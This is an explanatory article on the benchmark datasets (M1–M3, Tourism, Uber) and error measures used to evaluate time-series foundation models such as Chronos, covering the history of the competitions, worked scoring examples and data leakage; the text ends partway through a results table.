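# Forecasting benchmarks for time-series foundation models: the M-competitions, Tourism and Uber TLC datasets

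## What is tested, and how a forecast is scored

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a country's monthly tourist arrivals or the hourly number of taxi pickups in a district. For most of the history of forecasting, analysts fitted a separate statistical model to each series. Since about 2023, several research groups have worked on an alternative, the time-series foundation model (TSFM). Developers train a TSFM once on a large collection of series from many fields, called its pretraining corpus, and it then forecasts new series without refitting. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) counted 22 such models at leading machine-learning venues.

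Researchers compare time-series foundation models on public datasets, many of them old. The best known come from the M-competitions, a series of forecasting contests that the researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. Two other common choices are data from a tourism forecasting competition and a record of Uber pickups in New York in early 2015. Because anyone can download these datasets, they may end up in pretraining corpora. A good score may therefore reflect prior exposure to the same or similar data rather than forecasting skill.

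### Series, origins and three kinds of model

The forecast origin is the last time step whose data the model may use. The horizon, H, is the number of future steps to forecast, and the test window is the set of observations held back for scoring. If a monthly series runs to December 2010 and H is 12, the origin is December 2009 and the forecasts are scored against the twelve months of 2010.

Models differ in how much data they are fitted to. A local model is fitted to a single series, so a dataset of a thousand series needs a thousand separate fits. A common example is exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past values and gives recent ones more weight. A global model shares one set of parameters across all the series in a dataset, but it still forecasts each series from that series' own past (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*). A foundation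 model shares its parameters across datasets as well. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) describes a model family from Amazon trained on 28 datasets, with about 890,000 series and 84 billion observations.

A foundation model's training corpus may include the test window if that data was public when the developers built the corpus. This cannot happen with a local model that an analyst fits only to data from before the forecast origin.

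### Where the data come from and how evaluators split them

The Monash archive is one of two places where researchers mostly download the datasets. Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues set it up in *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) because existing collections suited local models better than global ones. It opened with 20 datasets and six very long single series, or 50 versions counting different frequencies and copies with the gaps filled in. It includes M1, M3, M4 and Tourism. Its file format has a field for the horizon, and the archive's own tests keep the original horizons for competition data, such as 18 months for the monthly M-competition series and 24 for monthly Tourism. The archive also supplies the scores of seven standard methods.

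The other place is GluonTS, a Python library for building deep-learning models of time series. *GluonTS* (2019), which introduced the library, also benchmarks its ready-made models on public datasets.

Copies of a dataset from different sources do not always match, and their names don't reliably show which data they contain. Meyer and colleagues found one electricity dataset under the name "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. The Monash archive's "Elecdemand" series is part of its Australian electricity data, divided by 1,000.

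In the usual test, the evaluator withholds the last H observations of every series, gives the model the rest, and scores one forecast per series. This fixed-origin design needs little computation, and it suits competitions because the organisers can keep the answers secret. But Hewamalage and colleagues warn that with only one forecast per series for each step ahead, the errors may reflect whatever happened in that stretch, such as a holiday season. They accept that one origin may be enough for M3 and M4, whose series do not line up in calendar time. That reasoning does not hold for a dataset whose series all end on the same day, because all the test windows then cover the same period.

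Alternatively, the evaluator can use a rolling origin, scoring forecasts from several successive origins. With twelve quarters of data and H = 4, origins after quarters 6, 7 and 8 give three overlapping test windows. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a comparison of retail forecasting models, uses this design because several origins capture seasonal shifts and changes of level or trend that a single one can miss. Its training data grow with each step (an expanding window); other evaluators keep the length constant by dropping the oldest observations. Analysts usually refit classical models at every origin. A foundation model needs only the longer history as input, so the only added computation is for the extra forecasts.

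Meyer and colleagues observe that most tests of foundation models use many series with one train-test split each. The results can still depend on which datasets are chosen. They cite work by Roque and colleagues in which 46 percent of the models compared could be made to look best by picking a suitable set of four test datasets.

### Scoring one forecast

A score needs something to compare with. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value of the same season one cycle earlier, so that last March's figure becomes the forecast for this March. Write $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the history, $\hat{y}$ for a forecast and $S$ for the number of observations in a cycle (4 for quarterly data, 12 for monthly). For the first cycle after the origin, the seasonal naive forecast is

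$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-S}, \qquad h = 1, \dots, S,$$

and for longer horizons it repeats the same cycle again. Simple as they are, these baselines can be hard to beat. In a random walk each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, and there, as Hewamalage and colleagues explain, the naive forecast is the best possible one. A complex model that comes out ahead of it has been lucky.

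The following quarterly series serves as an example for all the scores.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, year 1 | 100 | 120 | 110 | 130 |
| History, year 2 | 104 | 124 | 114 | 134 |
| Actual values, year 3 (test window) | 108 | 128 | 118 | 138 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 104 | 124 | 114 | 134 |
| A better forecast | 109 | 129 | 119 | 139 |

**MASE.** The mean absolute scaled error divides the forecast's average error by the average error that the seasonal naive method made on the history:

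$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-S}\sum_{t=S+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-S}|}$$

In the example, each value in year 2 is 4 higher than in the same quarter of year 1, so the denominator, or scale, is 4. The seasonal naive forecast is off by 4 in each quarter of year 3 and scores 4/4 = 1. The better forecast is off by 1 in each quarter and scores 1/4 = 0.25. Because the units cancel, an analyst can average scores across series of very different sizes.

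Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* after finding that the measures used in the M and M3 competitions can become infinite or undefined on ordinary data. In one of their examples, a series from M3, the problem arose because consecutive observations had the same value.

MASE divides a forecast's error in the test window by the seasonal naive forecast's error in the history. The test window can be harder to forecast than the history, so comparing MASE with 1 does not always show whether a forecast beat the seasonal naive one. On the monthly M4 series, for example, Ansari and colleagues report a MASE of 1.26 for the seasonal naive forecast, so a model with a MASE of 1.1 would have beaten it.

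**sMAPE.** The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which M3 and M4 used, divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{|y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}|}{(|y_{T+h}| + |\hat{y}_{T+h}|)/2}$$

Here the seasonal naive forecast scores 3.3 percent and the better forecast 0.8 percent. Despite its name, symmetric MAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67 percent and a forecast of 150 scores only 40 percent.

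sMAPE works even less well for counts with many zeros. When the actual value is zero, any forecast above zero gets the maximum error of 200 percent, whether it was 1 or 1,000, and when the forecast is also zero, the formula divides zero by zero. Godahewa and colleagues therefore report the ordinary sMAPE only for datasets where this does not happen, and add a modified version whose denominator cannot fall below 0.3. M4 combined sMAPE and MASE into its own score, the overall weighted average (OWA).

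**WQL.** Many newer models forecast a range of outcomes in the form of quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the value below which the model places 90 percent of the probability. The loss for a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\alpha$, when the actual value is $y$, is

$$QL_\alpha(q, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y - q) & \text{if } y > q \\ (1-\alpha)\,(q - y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

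Suppose the actual value is 108. A 0.9 quantile of 112 costs 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, while one of 104 costs 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because the actual value should rarely exceed that quantile. The weighted quantile loss adds up these losses over all series $i$ and time steps $t$ in the test windows, divides by the total of the actual values, and averages over $K$ levels:

$$\text{WQL} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{2\sum_{i,t} QL_{\alpha_k}(q^{(\alpha_k)}_{i,t},\, y_{i,t})}{\sum_{i,t} |y_{i,t}|}$$

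Ansari and colleagues use nine quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. If a model predicts the same number for all nine quantiles, the formula reduces to total absolute error divided by total actual value, which for the seasonal naive forecast above is 16/492, or 0.033. WQL sums over the whole dataset before dividing, so series with large values dominate, while MASE gives every series equal weight. A model that is good mainly at the series with large values can therefore do well on WQL and badly on MASE.

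### When the scale is wrong

MASE becomes unreliable when the history barely changes from one cycle to the next. If year 2 in the example were 100, 120, 110 and 131, three of the four year-on-year differences would be zero and the fourth would be 1, so the scale would drop from 4 to 0.25. The better forecast would still miss by 1 in each quarter, but its MASE would rise from 0.25 to 4, and the seasonal naive forecast would score 31. If the last value were 130, the scale would be zero and MASE would be undefined.

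This happens with real data too. The Monash archive has a dataset of total COVID-19 deaths in 266 countries and states between January and August 2020. Ansari and colleagues measured a MASE of 46.9 on it for the seasonal naive forecast and 30.6 for the best method they tried. The likely cause is that many series hardly moved for long stretches and climbed steeply at other times. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, describe how small denominators, which are most likely in short series, produce extreme values that dominate the average. The gap between mean and median gives some idea of the effect. Godahewa and colleagues report a mean MASE of 11.6 and a median of 3.7 for simple exponential smoothing on the hourly M4 series.

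The choice of S, the season length, can matter just as much. Ansari and colleagues give seven as the season length for daily data. Yet in their results the naive and seasonal naive forecasts have identical MASE scores on the daily M4 series (3.278) and on daily Uber pickups (1.378), which is hard to explain unless the season length was one. The exponential smoothing scores also suggest this. On the daily M4 series, exponential smoothing scores 3.27 in their paper and 1.24 in that of Godahewa and colleagues, with the same 14-day horizon, whereas on the monthly series the two papers nearly agree (0.97 and 0.95). MASE values from different papers are therefore not comparable until someone has checked the season length. A baseline that only repeats the previous day's value is also easier to beat on data with a weekly pattern.

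### Combining scores across datasets

A plain average of MASE over many datasets would be largely a score on COVID-19 deaths. Ansari and colleagues instead divide a model's score on each dataset by the seasonal naive score on that dataset, and then take the geometric mean of the ratios. With $s_d$ for the model's score on dataset $d$, $b_d$ for the baseline's and $D$ datasets, the combined relative score is

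$$R = \left(\prod_{d=1}^{D} \frac{s_d}{b_d}\right)^{1/D}$$

A value of 0.7 means that the model's error is, on this average, 30 percent below the baseline's. Each dataset counts equally, however many series it holds. A model that failed to finish on a dataset gets a ratio of 1 there, the same as a tie with the baseline.

The geometric mean is used because an arithmetic mean of ratios can mislead. Davydenko and Fildes give the example of a method whose error is half the benchmark's on one series and double on another. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the method looks 25 percent worse than the benchmark. If the method and benchmark swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the mean is still 1.25, so the benchmark looks worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. It also keeps the ranking of models the same whichever baseline is chosen, because a new baseline multiplies every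 model's result by the same constant.

This fixes only part of the problem, because each dataset's MASE is itself an arithmetic mean over series, and Davydenko and Fildes object to that averaging.

A combined score also doesn't show which datasets an advantage comes from. Across 27 datasets, halving the error on one lowers the combined score by about 2.5 percent, which is roughly the gap in WQL between the two largest Chronos models on a benchmark of that size (0.645 and 0.662). An unfair advantage on one dataset could therefore change the ranking of models with similar scores.

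### In-domain tests, zero-shot tests and leakage

In an in-domain test, the developers train the model on the earlier part of each series and hold out only the end. In a zero-shot test, the pretraining corpus contains no part of the dataset. Chronos has a benchmark of each type. The labels depend on both the model and the dataset, so a dataset that is zero-shot for one model may be training data for another. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets across the 22 models and found that only 6 percent had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models.

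Direct leakage means that all or part of the test series was in the pretraining corpus. In-domain tests involve a mild, disclosed form of leakage, since the model has seen the series' history. Leakage is damaging when the corpus also contains the test window.

Indirect leakage occurs when the test series is absent from the corpus but closely related series covering the same period are present. Hewamalage and colleagues had already described a version of it for global models. The series in M3 and M4 do not line up in time, so the training part of one series can cover the same months as another's test window. If a recession falls in those months, the model can learn its effects from the first series and use them to forecast the second.

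Work by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid in 2024, described by Meyer and colleagues, gives a sense of how much leakage can lower a model's error. The model forecast metro ridership after training only on other transport series. Its mean absolute error was 439 when those series stopped before the metro test period and 248 when they continued through it. This setting was close to ideal for leakage because nearly all the training series moved with metro ridership.

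Meyer and colleagues then trained a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and had it forecast the S&P 500, an American index outside the training data, through the crash of early 2020. When the training data for the seven indices ran to the end of 2020, the average error up to the first of May was about 190, compared with 217 when it ended in December 2019. The model with the leaked data had the lower error in eight of ten runs. After the first of May the errors were nearly equal (108.3 and 108.7), which is evidence against the idea that the extra data had simply made a better model. This was a single event and a small model, though, and they regard the size of the effect in real foundation models as largely unknown.

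Researchers also disagree about whether training on the test data at another frequency counts as leakage. Some model developers treat hourly and daily versions of a series as practically independent. Meyer and colleagues argue that they are not, because both have the same trends and seasonal patterns. In their view, a model trained on hourly counts has an unfair advantage when tested on daily totals of the same counts.

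## M1, M2 and M3: the competitions of 1982 to 2000

Researchers scored forecasts on withheld observations long before foundation models existed. The practice became more common in the 1970s and 1980s, during a dispute over whether complicated statistical methods forecast better than simple ones. M1, the first of the M-competition datasets, came out of that dispute.

### The dispute behind M1

In the 1970s, many academic forecasters thought George Box and Gwilym Jenkins's method was the most accurate available. The analyst studies one series at a time and chooses an ARIMA model, an equation that relates each value to earlier values and earlier forecast errors. Paul Newbold and Clive Granger's 1974 study of 106 series favoured the method.

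Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, then tested a wider range of methods on 111 series, and simple methods outperformed Box-Jenkins. They presented the work at the Royal Statistical Society, where several members did not believe the result. Hyndman quotes from the discussion in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Chris Chatfield suspected that the result reflected the skill of the analysts, who he thought were more comfortable with simple procedures. Maurice Priestley argued that performance depends on the model a series follows and on the analyst's ability to identify it. Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted his theory.

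They also organised a larger study, *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982), in which experts in the various methods produced the forecasts, so that the results would be harder to dismiss on grounds of competence. The Box-Jenkins specialist spent an average of more than an hour on each series, while nearly all the other methods ran automatically.

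### What M1 contains

M1 has 1,001 series. "Micro" in the table means data from single firms and their divisions, and "macro" means national output and its components.

| Type of series | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 57 | 42 | 203 | 302 |
| Industry | 35 | 18 | 183 | 236 |
| Macro | 59 | 104 | 156 | 319 |
| Demographic | 30 | 39 | 75 | 144 |
| All | 181 | 203 | 617 | 1,001 |
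| Horizon | 6 | 8 | 18 | |

The organisers selected series by quota rather than at random, to get a wide spread of sources and of starting and ending dates. The monthly series are the most numerous and have the longest horizon, so they supply about 80 percent of the values to be forecast, and an overall average mostly reflects results on monthly data.

The study compared 24 methods, counting variants such as the same smoothing formula with and without seasonal adjustment. Three of them, including Box-Jenkins, took too much work to run on every series, so experts in those methods forecast a subsample of 111, taking every ninth series starting with the fourth. The subsample had 20 yearly, 23 quarterly and 68 monthly series.

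The rules barred everyone from using the test windows to choose or fit a model. But the test values already existed, and Makridakis and colleagues soon offered a computer tape with the original series and all the forecasts to anyone who wrote to them. Researchers have therefore had access to the M1 test windows for more than forty years.

### What the organisers found

Sophisticated methods did not, on the whole, forecast better than simple ones. The paper's reference method was single exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data, which divides out the average seasonal pattern, smooths what is left, and puts the pattern back. The organisers ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks. Across all 1,001 series, the average ranks of four of the strongest alternatives differed from that of the reference method by at most 0.09. Only differences above 0.23 were significant at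 the 1 percent level.

The differences were larger within subgroups. Holt's method, which adds a trend to the smoothing formula, ranked about one place better than the reference on yearly series but 0.15 places worse on monthly ones. Among the more elaborate methods, Lewandowski's was more accurate than Parzen's on micro series (an average error of 13.7 versus 18.4 percent) but less accurate on macro series (18.2 versus 11.2 percent). The rankings also changed with the forecast horizon and the accuracy measure.

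A plain average of six simple methods did better overall than the individual methods. Robert Winkler, one of the nine authors, later reported in a reply that this average beat a given competing method on 59 percent of the series overall, and on 53 to 70 percent depending on the method.

In the 1982 paper's analysis of variance, accuracy varied far more between series than between horizons, and it varied least between methods. When the data is used as a benchmark, the choice of series can therefore easily outweigh the difference between two methods.

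For *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, Armstrong and Lusk (1983) invited outside experts to comment. One of them, Robert McLaughlin, examined forecasts up to a year ahead for the 68 monthly series in the subsample. The simple naive forecast missed by 20 percent on average, and the best of the 15 models he listed removed 38 percent of that error. But only six of the 15 beat a naive forecast that included the seasonal pattern. He concluded that the models had beaten the simple naive forecast only by predicting seasonality.

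### Sampling, automation and the single origin

Newbold, by now a commentator, objected that most of these methods ran without anyone looking at the series, whereas practitioners think about their data. He also thought detailed case studies would teach forecasters more than any further competition. Makridakis answered that a manufacturer with a thousand products has to rely on automatic forecasts.

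Newbold's other complaint, which has held up better, was about sampling. No one can draw a random sample of all time series, or even of some well-defined class of them, so he argued that formal statistical inference from such a collection is impossible. Robert Fildes, who had run one of the methods, replied that agricultural experiments do not start with random fields either. His reply is a fair defence of running the competition, but neither it nor a significance test on M1 shows which other series the results apply to.

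David Pack objected to using only one forecast origin per series. To show the problem, he used one model to forecast a well-known series of monthly airline passengers from seven successive origins. The mean squared error for the first twelve months ranged from 83 to 196 (in his units), and for the second year the largest value was 4.9 times the smallest. Errors at different horizons from the same origin were also correlated, so eighteen monthly errors contain much less information than eighteen independent ones.

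Robert Carbone and Allan Andersen, two of the competitors, checked this on the 111 series. They forecast one step ahead from a rolling origin, without refitting. This gave 1,528 errors each for Box-Jenkins and AEP, Carbone's automatic method.

| Mean absolute percentage error, one step ahead | Box-Jenkins | AEP |
|---|---|---|
| Single origin (111 forecasts) | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Rolling origin (1,528 forecasts) | 9.8 | 10.2 |

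Carbone took the similar error levels as proof that one origin had been enough. He was right about the average size of the error, but the two methods swapped order when many origins were used, on the median error as well (5.3 against 4.6 from one origin, 5.2 against 5.4 from many). The gaps were too small for 111 series and one origin to show which method was better.

### M2: forecasts made in real time

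The second competition, M2, addressed several of these objections but had only 29 series: 23 from four companies and six of American macroeconomic data. The organisers sent out the first batch of data in the summer of 1987, sent updated figures in October and collected forecasts by the end of November. A second round followed a year later, after the participants had received an analysis of their first attempts. Forecasters could use their own judgement and put questions to the companies through an intermediary. Five human forecasters and eleven automatic methods took part, and the results, published in 1993, agreed with those of M1. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) note that simple methods beat ARIMA models in the 1979 study, M1 and M2. Because the values to be forecast had not yet been recorded, they could not leak into a model. But 29 series are far too few to distinguish methods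 of similar accuracy.

### M3

Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-Competition*, returned to the design of M1 with three times as many series. They hoped to draw in newer methods, neural networks in particular, and called the contest a final attempt to settle the question of accuracy. The International Institute of Forecasters gives this breakdown, to which the last row adds the horizons:

| Type of series | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | Total |
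|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 146 | 204 | 474 | 4 | 828 |
| Industry | 102 | 83 | 334 | 0 | 519 |
| Macro | 83 | 336 | 312 | 0 | 731 |
| Finance | 58 | 76 | 145 | 29 | 308 |
| Demographic | 245 | 57 | 111 | 0 | 413 |
| Other | 11 | 0 | 52 | 141 | 204 |
| All | 645 | 756 | 1,428 | 174 | 3,003 |
| Horizon | 6 | 8 | 18 | 8 | |

The 174 series in the "Other" column are not yearly, quarterly or monthly. Many modern collections leave them out, so a score on "M3" may cover 2,829 series instead of all 3,003, and two published results may not be directly comparable.

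Entrants did not see the test values, according to the blog post *R vs Autobox vs ForecastPro vs …*. The training and test values of every series are now public in the R package Mcomp, along with the original forecasts.

M3 compared 24 methods. A new method called Theta was the most accurate by sMAPE, followed by two commercial programs, ForecastPro and ForecastX. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that M3 confirmed the earlier findings about simplicity. Hyndman points out that this was not obvious from the top-ranked methods. ForecastPro's procedure for choosing between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models is not simple, and the original description of Theta was too confusing for anyone to have called the method simple at the time.

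### How the Theta method works

Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos designed Theta to treat a series' long-run direction separately from its recent movements. It starts from a straight line $a + bt$ fitted to the history $y_t$ by least squares. From this it builds new versions of the series, the theta lines:

$$Z_t(\theta) = \theta\, y_t + (1-\theta)(a + bt)$$

The number θ controls how far the new series departs from the straight line. With θ = 1 it is the original series, with θ = 0 all the fluctuations vanish and only the line remains, and with θ = 2 every departure from the line doubles. The M3 version has five steps:

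1. Test for seasonality, and if there is any, divide it out.
2. Compute the theta lines for θ = 0 and θ = 2.
3. Extend the first as a straight line.
4. Forecast the second by single exponential smoothing, which gives the same value for every future step.
5. Average the two forecasts and put the seasonal pattern back.

Take a yearly series with the values 10, 14, 12 and 16. The fitted line is 9 + 1.6*t*.

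| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (forecast) | 6 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 14 | 12 | 16 | | |
| θ = 0 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 17.0 | 18.6 |
| θ = 2 | 9.4 | 15.8 | 10.2 | 16.6 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Theta forecast | | | | | 15.5 | 16.3 |

The 14.0 comes from smoothing the θ = 2 row with a weight of one half on each new value. The smoothed level starts at 9.4, then moves to 12.6, 11.4 and 14.0.

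The final forecast rises by 0.8 a year, half the slope of the fitted line. In 2003, Hyndman and Baki Billah showed that the method is little more than exponential smoothing with a drift term. Halving the trend is the core of the method and may explain part of its success. In M1, several methods had overshot by extending past trends too far, and Lewandowski's method, which flattened trends, had done best at long horizons.

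Theta's winning margin was small. Its sMAPE was about 4 percent lower than that of a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods.

### Which differences were real

The M3 organisers drew their conclusions from averages, without significance tests. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) supplied the tests in *The M3 Competition*. Their procedure ranks the methods on every series, averages each method's ranks, and compares these averages with that of the best method and with the overall mean. *Accuracy of forecasting methods*, a tutorial on an equivalent test, describes a version that gives each average rank a confidence interval and treats methods whose intervals overlap as indistinguishable.

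Koning and colleagues found that some M3 methods were significantly better than others, so the ranking was not just noise. They confirmed that complexity and accuracy were unrelated, and found a significant relationship among the accuracy measures, which weakens the earlier warning that the order of the methods depends on the measure. They judged one well-known conclusion, that a combination beats the methods it combines, "not proven" by the 3,003 M3 series, though this does not refute the many other results in favour of combining.

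### Neural networks on M3

M3 included only one neural network, and it did poorly. In 2006 Sven Crone organised a follow-up competition, NN3, using 111 of M3's monthly series. More than 60 algorithms were submitted, and according to Hyndman, none outperformed the original M3 entrants. He attributes this to the shortness of the series, the longest of which had 126 observations for training.

In 2018 Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos published a larger comparison on 1,045 monthly M3 series. Eight statistical methods were more accurate than the machine-learning ones at every horizon, on both measures used. Researchers often cited the result as a general judgment on machine learning in forecasting, but later work narrowed it considerably. Vitor Cerqueira, Luis Torgo and Carlos Soares found in 2019 that statistical methods had an advantage only for very small samples, and that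 machine learning improved relative to them as the series grew longer. Makridakis and several co-authors later tested deep-learning models from the GluonTS library on M3. Combinations of deep networks beat most of the standard methods, especially on monthly data and at long horizons, but needed far more computing time.

The 2018 models had learned from one short series at a time, so the old result says little about global or foundation models.

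### What M1 and M3 can show about a foundation model

Developers still use both datasets, for example in the zero-shot tests of Chronos. Their age and size limit what developers can conclude from these tests.

The series are very short. M1's shortest have 15 yearly observations, and removing the six test values leaves nine as input. The denominator of MASE is then an average of eight year-on-year changes, so one unusual year can shift the score considerably. M3's yearly histories have at least 14 observations. No history in either dataset is longer than 132 observations, so testing on them cannot show whether a model makes good use of a long history.

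The datasets are also old and rather uniform. The journal received the M1 paper in June 1981, so all of the M1 data are from before then, and M3 ends before 2000. Nearly all the data are business, economic or demographic, and every value is positive. *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality* compares such benchmarks with the much larger M4 collection and concludes that many popular ones may deviate from real-world data. It uses M4 to represent the real world, which is open to question, but the tables in the M1 and M3 papers clearly show the narrow range of those datasets.

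The series are also thinly documented. The 1982 paper sorts them into broad types and describes their origin only as firms, industries and nations. A developer can search a pretraining corpus for exact copies of a series, but will struggle to find revised or renamed versions without knowing its precise source, so indirect leakage is hard to rule out.

Finally, there are few series for telling good models apart. If two models are equally accurate, each has an even chance of doing better on a given series. On M1's 181 yearly series, one model would have to win about 58 percent of the time for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The threshold is about 53 percent on all of M1, about 52 percent on all of M3, and 75 percent on the 20 yearly series of the old subsample. These figures assume that the series are independent, but many describe the same economies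 in the same years, so the real thresholds are higher. They rise again when an evaluator compares ten models instead of two.

A small amount of leakage could push a model past such a threshold. If one of two equally good models had memorised the endings of 29 of the 181 yearly series, it would win on those 29 and, on average, on half of the other 152. That makes 105 wins, or 58 percent of the series.

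## The Tourism competition dataset

For *The tourism forecasting competition*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2011) collected only measurements of tourism demand, whereas the organisers of M1 chose their series for variety. Forecasters usually express tourism demand as arrivals, nights stayed or money spent. Some series came from tourism bodies and the rest from academics who had used them in earlier forecasting studies.

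Because the competition covered only tourism, it could compare models with and without explanatory variables, which earlier competitions had not done. The models without them were more accurate, even though incomes, prices and exchange rates should affect demand for travel. Using a single field also partly answers Newbold's complaint that the M1 series did not represent any definable class. The Tourism series do belong to one, although they are the series that suppliers happened to have and not a random sample.

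Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because only the demand series are public. In *Tourism competition data* (freerangestats.info, 2016), Peter Ellis, who worked on New Zealand's official tourism forecasts, announced an R package containing the demand series and regretted that the rest of the data was unavailable.

### What the dataset contains

The collection has 1,311 series. The lengths in this table include the test window, except in the last row.

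| | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 366 | 427 | 518 |
| Horizon | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Shortest series | 91 | 30 | 11 |
| Median length | 330 | 110 | 27 |
| Longest series | 333 | 130 | 47 |
| Shortest history without the test window | 67 | 22 | 7 |

Most of the monthly histories are more than twice as long as the longest in M1 or M3. The yearly histories are very short, and the shortest has only six year-on-year changes from which to calculate the denominator of MASE. Yearly series are the most numerous but account for only about 15 percent of the values to be forecast.

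The median series covers about 27 years at every frequency, so some yearly series may be totals of monthly or quarterly ones. The R package doesn't describe the series, so a developer would have to compare the numbers to find out. The selection also changed before publication. The working paper of the same title (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2008) counted 380 monthly and 530 yearly series, 26 more in total than the final version.

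### The naive forecast on yearly data

Athanasopoulos and colleagues found that three automatic methods forecast the monthly and quarterly series accurately. Two of them also gave prediction intervals that contained the actual values about as often as they should. On yearly data, however, the naive forecast was hard to beat.

Ellis later ran four methods on the whole collection for *tourism comp*, the guide to the Tcomp package. His percentage errors for the naive forecasts match the 2011 paper exactly. His other figures differ, which he expected for the three statistical methods because the software had changed. The table shows his averages over the full forecast horizon. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, divides each error by the actual value, and "naive" means seasonal naive for monthly and quarterly data.

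| | Monthly MAPE | Monthly MASE | Quarterly MAPE | Quarterly MASE | Yearly MAPE | Yearly MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 26.1 | 1.60 | 16.5 | 1.60 | 30.6 | 3.19 |
| Exponential smoothing | 21.1 | 1.54 | 15.3 | 1.59 | 24.9 | 3.00 |
| Theta | 22.4 | 1.65 | 15.9 | 1.66 | 23.3 | 2.73 |
| Naive | 22.6 | 1.63 | 16.5 | 1.70 | 23.6 | 3.01 |

On the yearly series, ARIMA does much worse than the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. Exponential smoothing matches the naive forecast on MASE and does worse on MAPE. Only Theta, the winner of M3, beats it on both measures, though only barely on MAPE.

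The growth in the naive forecast's error suggests why. Its MASE rises from 1.58 one year ahead to 4.40 four years ahead, a factor of 2.8. The factor would be about 2, the square root of 4, for a random walk and 4 for a straight-line trend, so the yearly series probably had some trend with a lot of noise around it. A method typically has 23 observations to estimate that trend, and if it gets the slope wrong, the error grows with every further year. Theta, which extends only half of the fitted trend, barely beats the naive forecast one year ahead (1.56) but clearly beats it four years ahead (3.87).

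Sudden breaks add to the difficulty. The history of one yearly series, Y5, ends in 2003 with a fall of 32 percent:

| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series Y5 | 172,654 | 116,966 | 169,661 | 204,625 | 213,837 | 234,763 |

The naive forecast is 116,966 for all four test years, which gives a MASE of 5.6. Repeating the 2002 value instead would have given 2.2. Nothing in the series shows whether such a fall will last. The SARS epidemic, which cut travel to East Asia in 2003, may be the cause, but that is a guess without a description of the series.

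The seasonal naive forecast is a strong baseline at some horizons, even on seasonal data. One month ahead, its MASE is 1.29, compared with 1.08 for ARIMA, but it has the lowest MASE of the four methods at twelve months ahead (1.16) and four quarters ahead (1.27). It repeats the latest observation when forecasting one full cycle ahead, and an observation that is eleven months old when forecasting one month ahead.

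### The Kaggle contest

In 2010 Athanasopoulos and Hyndman opened the same series to the public on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The first part of the contest covered the yearly series. KDnuggets' *Kaggle competitions* (2010) reported that 21 teams had beaten the best method in the original paper, so the yearly series were more predictable than the first results had suggested. The second part covered the monthly and quarterly series and offered a prize of 500 Australian dollars and an invitation to write a paper about the winning method.

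Lee Baker, an engineer from New Mexico, entered the competition with Jeremy Howard, who later became Kaggle's president. Baker and Howard (2011) report in *Winning methods for forecasting tourism time series* that their team had the lowest MASE in the first part and the second lowest in the second part. Hyndman names Phil Brierley as the other winner.

Kaggle gave entrants an instant score on a public leaderboard and let them revise and resubmit their forecasts. In *The value of feedback in forecasting competitions*, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2011) concluded that this feedback significantly improved accuracy. Hyndman attributes the improvement to the teams spurring each other on during the contest.

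Part of the gain may have come from information about the test values that entrants got from their leaderboard scores. If an entrant raises every forecast by 5 percent and the score improves, the actual values were probably higher than the first forecasts. Someone forecasting a real future could not find this out in advance. How much this helped depends on how many of the same observations were used for the public and final scores.

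Developers of foundation models can get the same kind of feedback by scoring each trial version on Tourism. If they release the version that does best, the test windows have influenced the choice of model even when the pretraining corpus contains no Tourism series, so searching the corpus for copies would not reveal the influence.

### How Chronos scored

All three Tourism sets are zero-shot tests for Chronos. Ansari and colleagues compared it with local statistical methods and with task-specific neural networks, which they trained separately on each dataset, excluding its test windows. The table gives the WQL of selected models (lower is better). N-BEATS and TFT are task-specific networks, and SCUM is an ensemble of statistical models.

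| WQL | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, largest (710 million parameters) | 0.100 | 0.061 | 0.183 |
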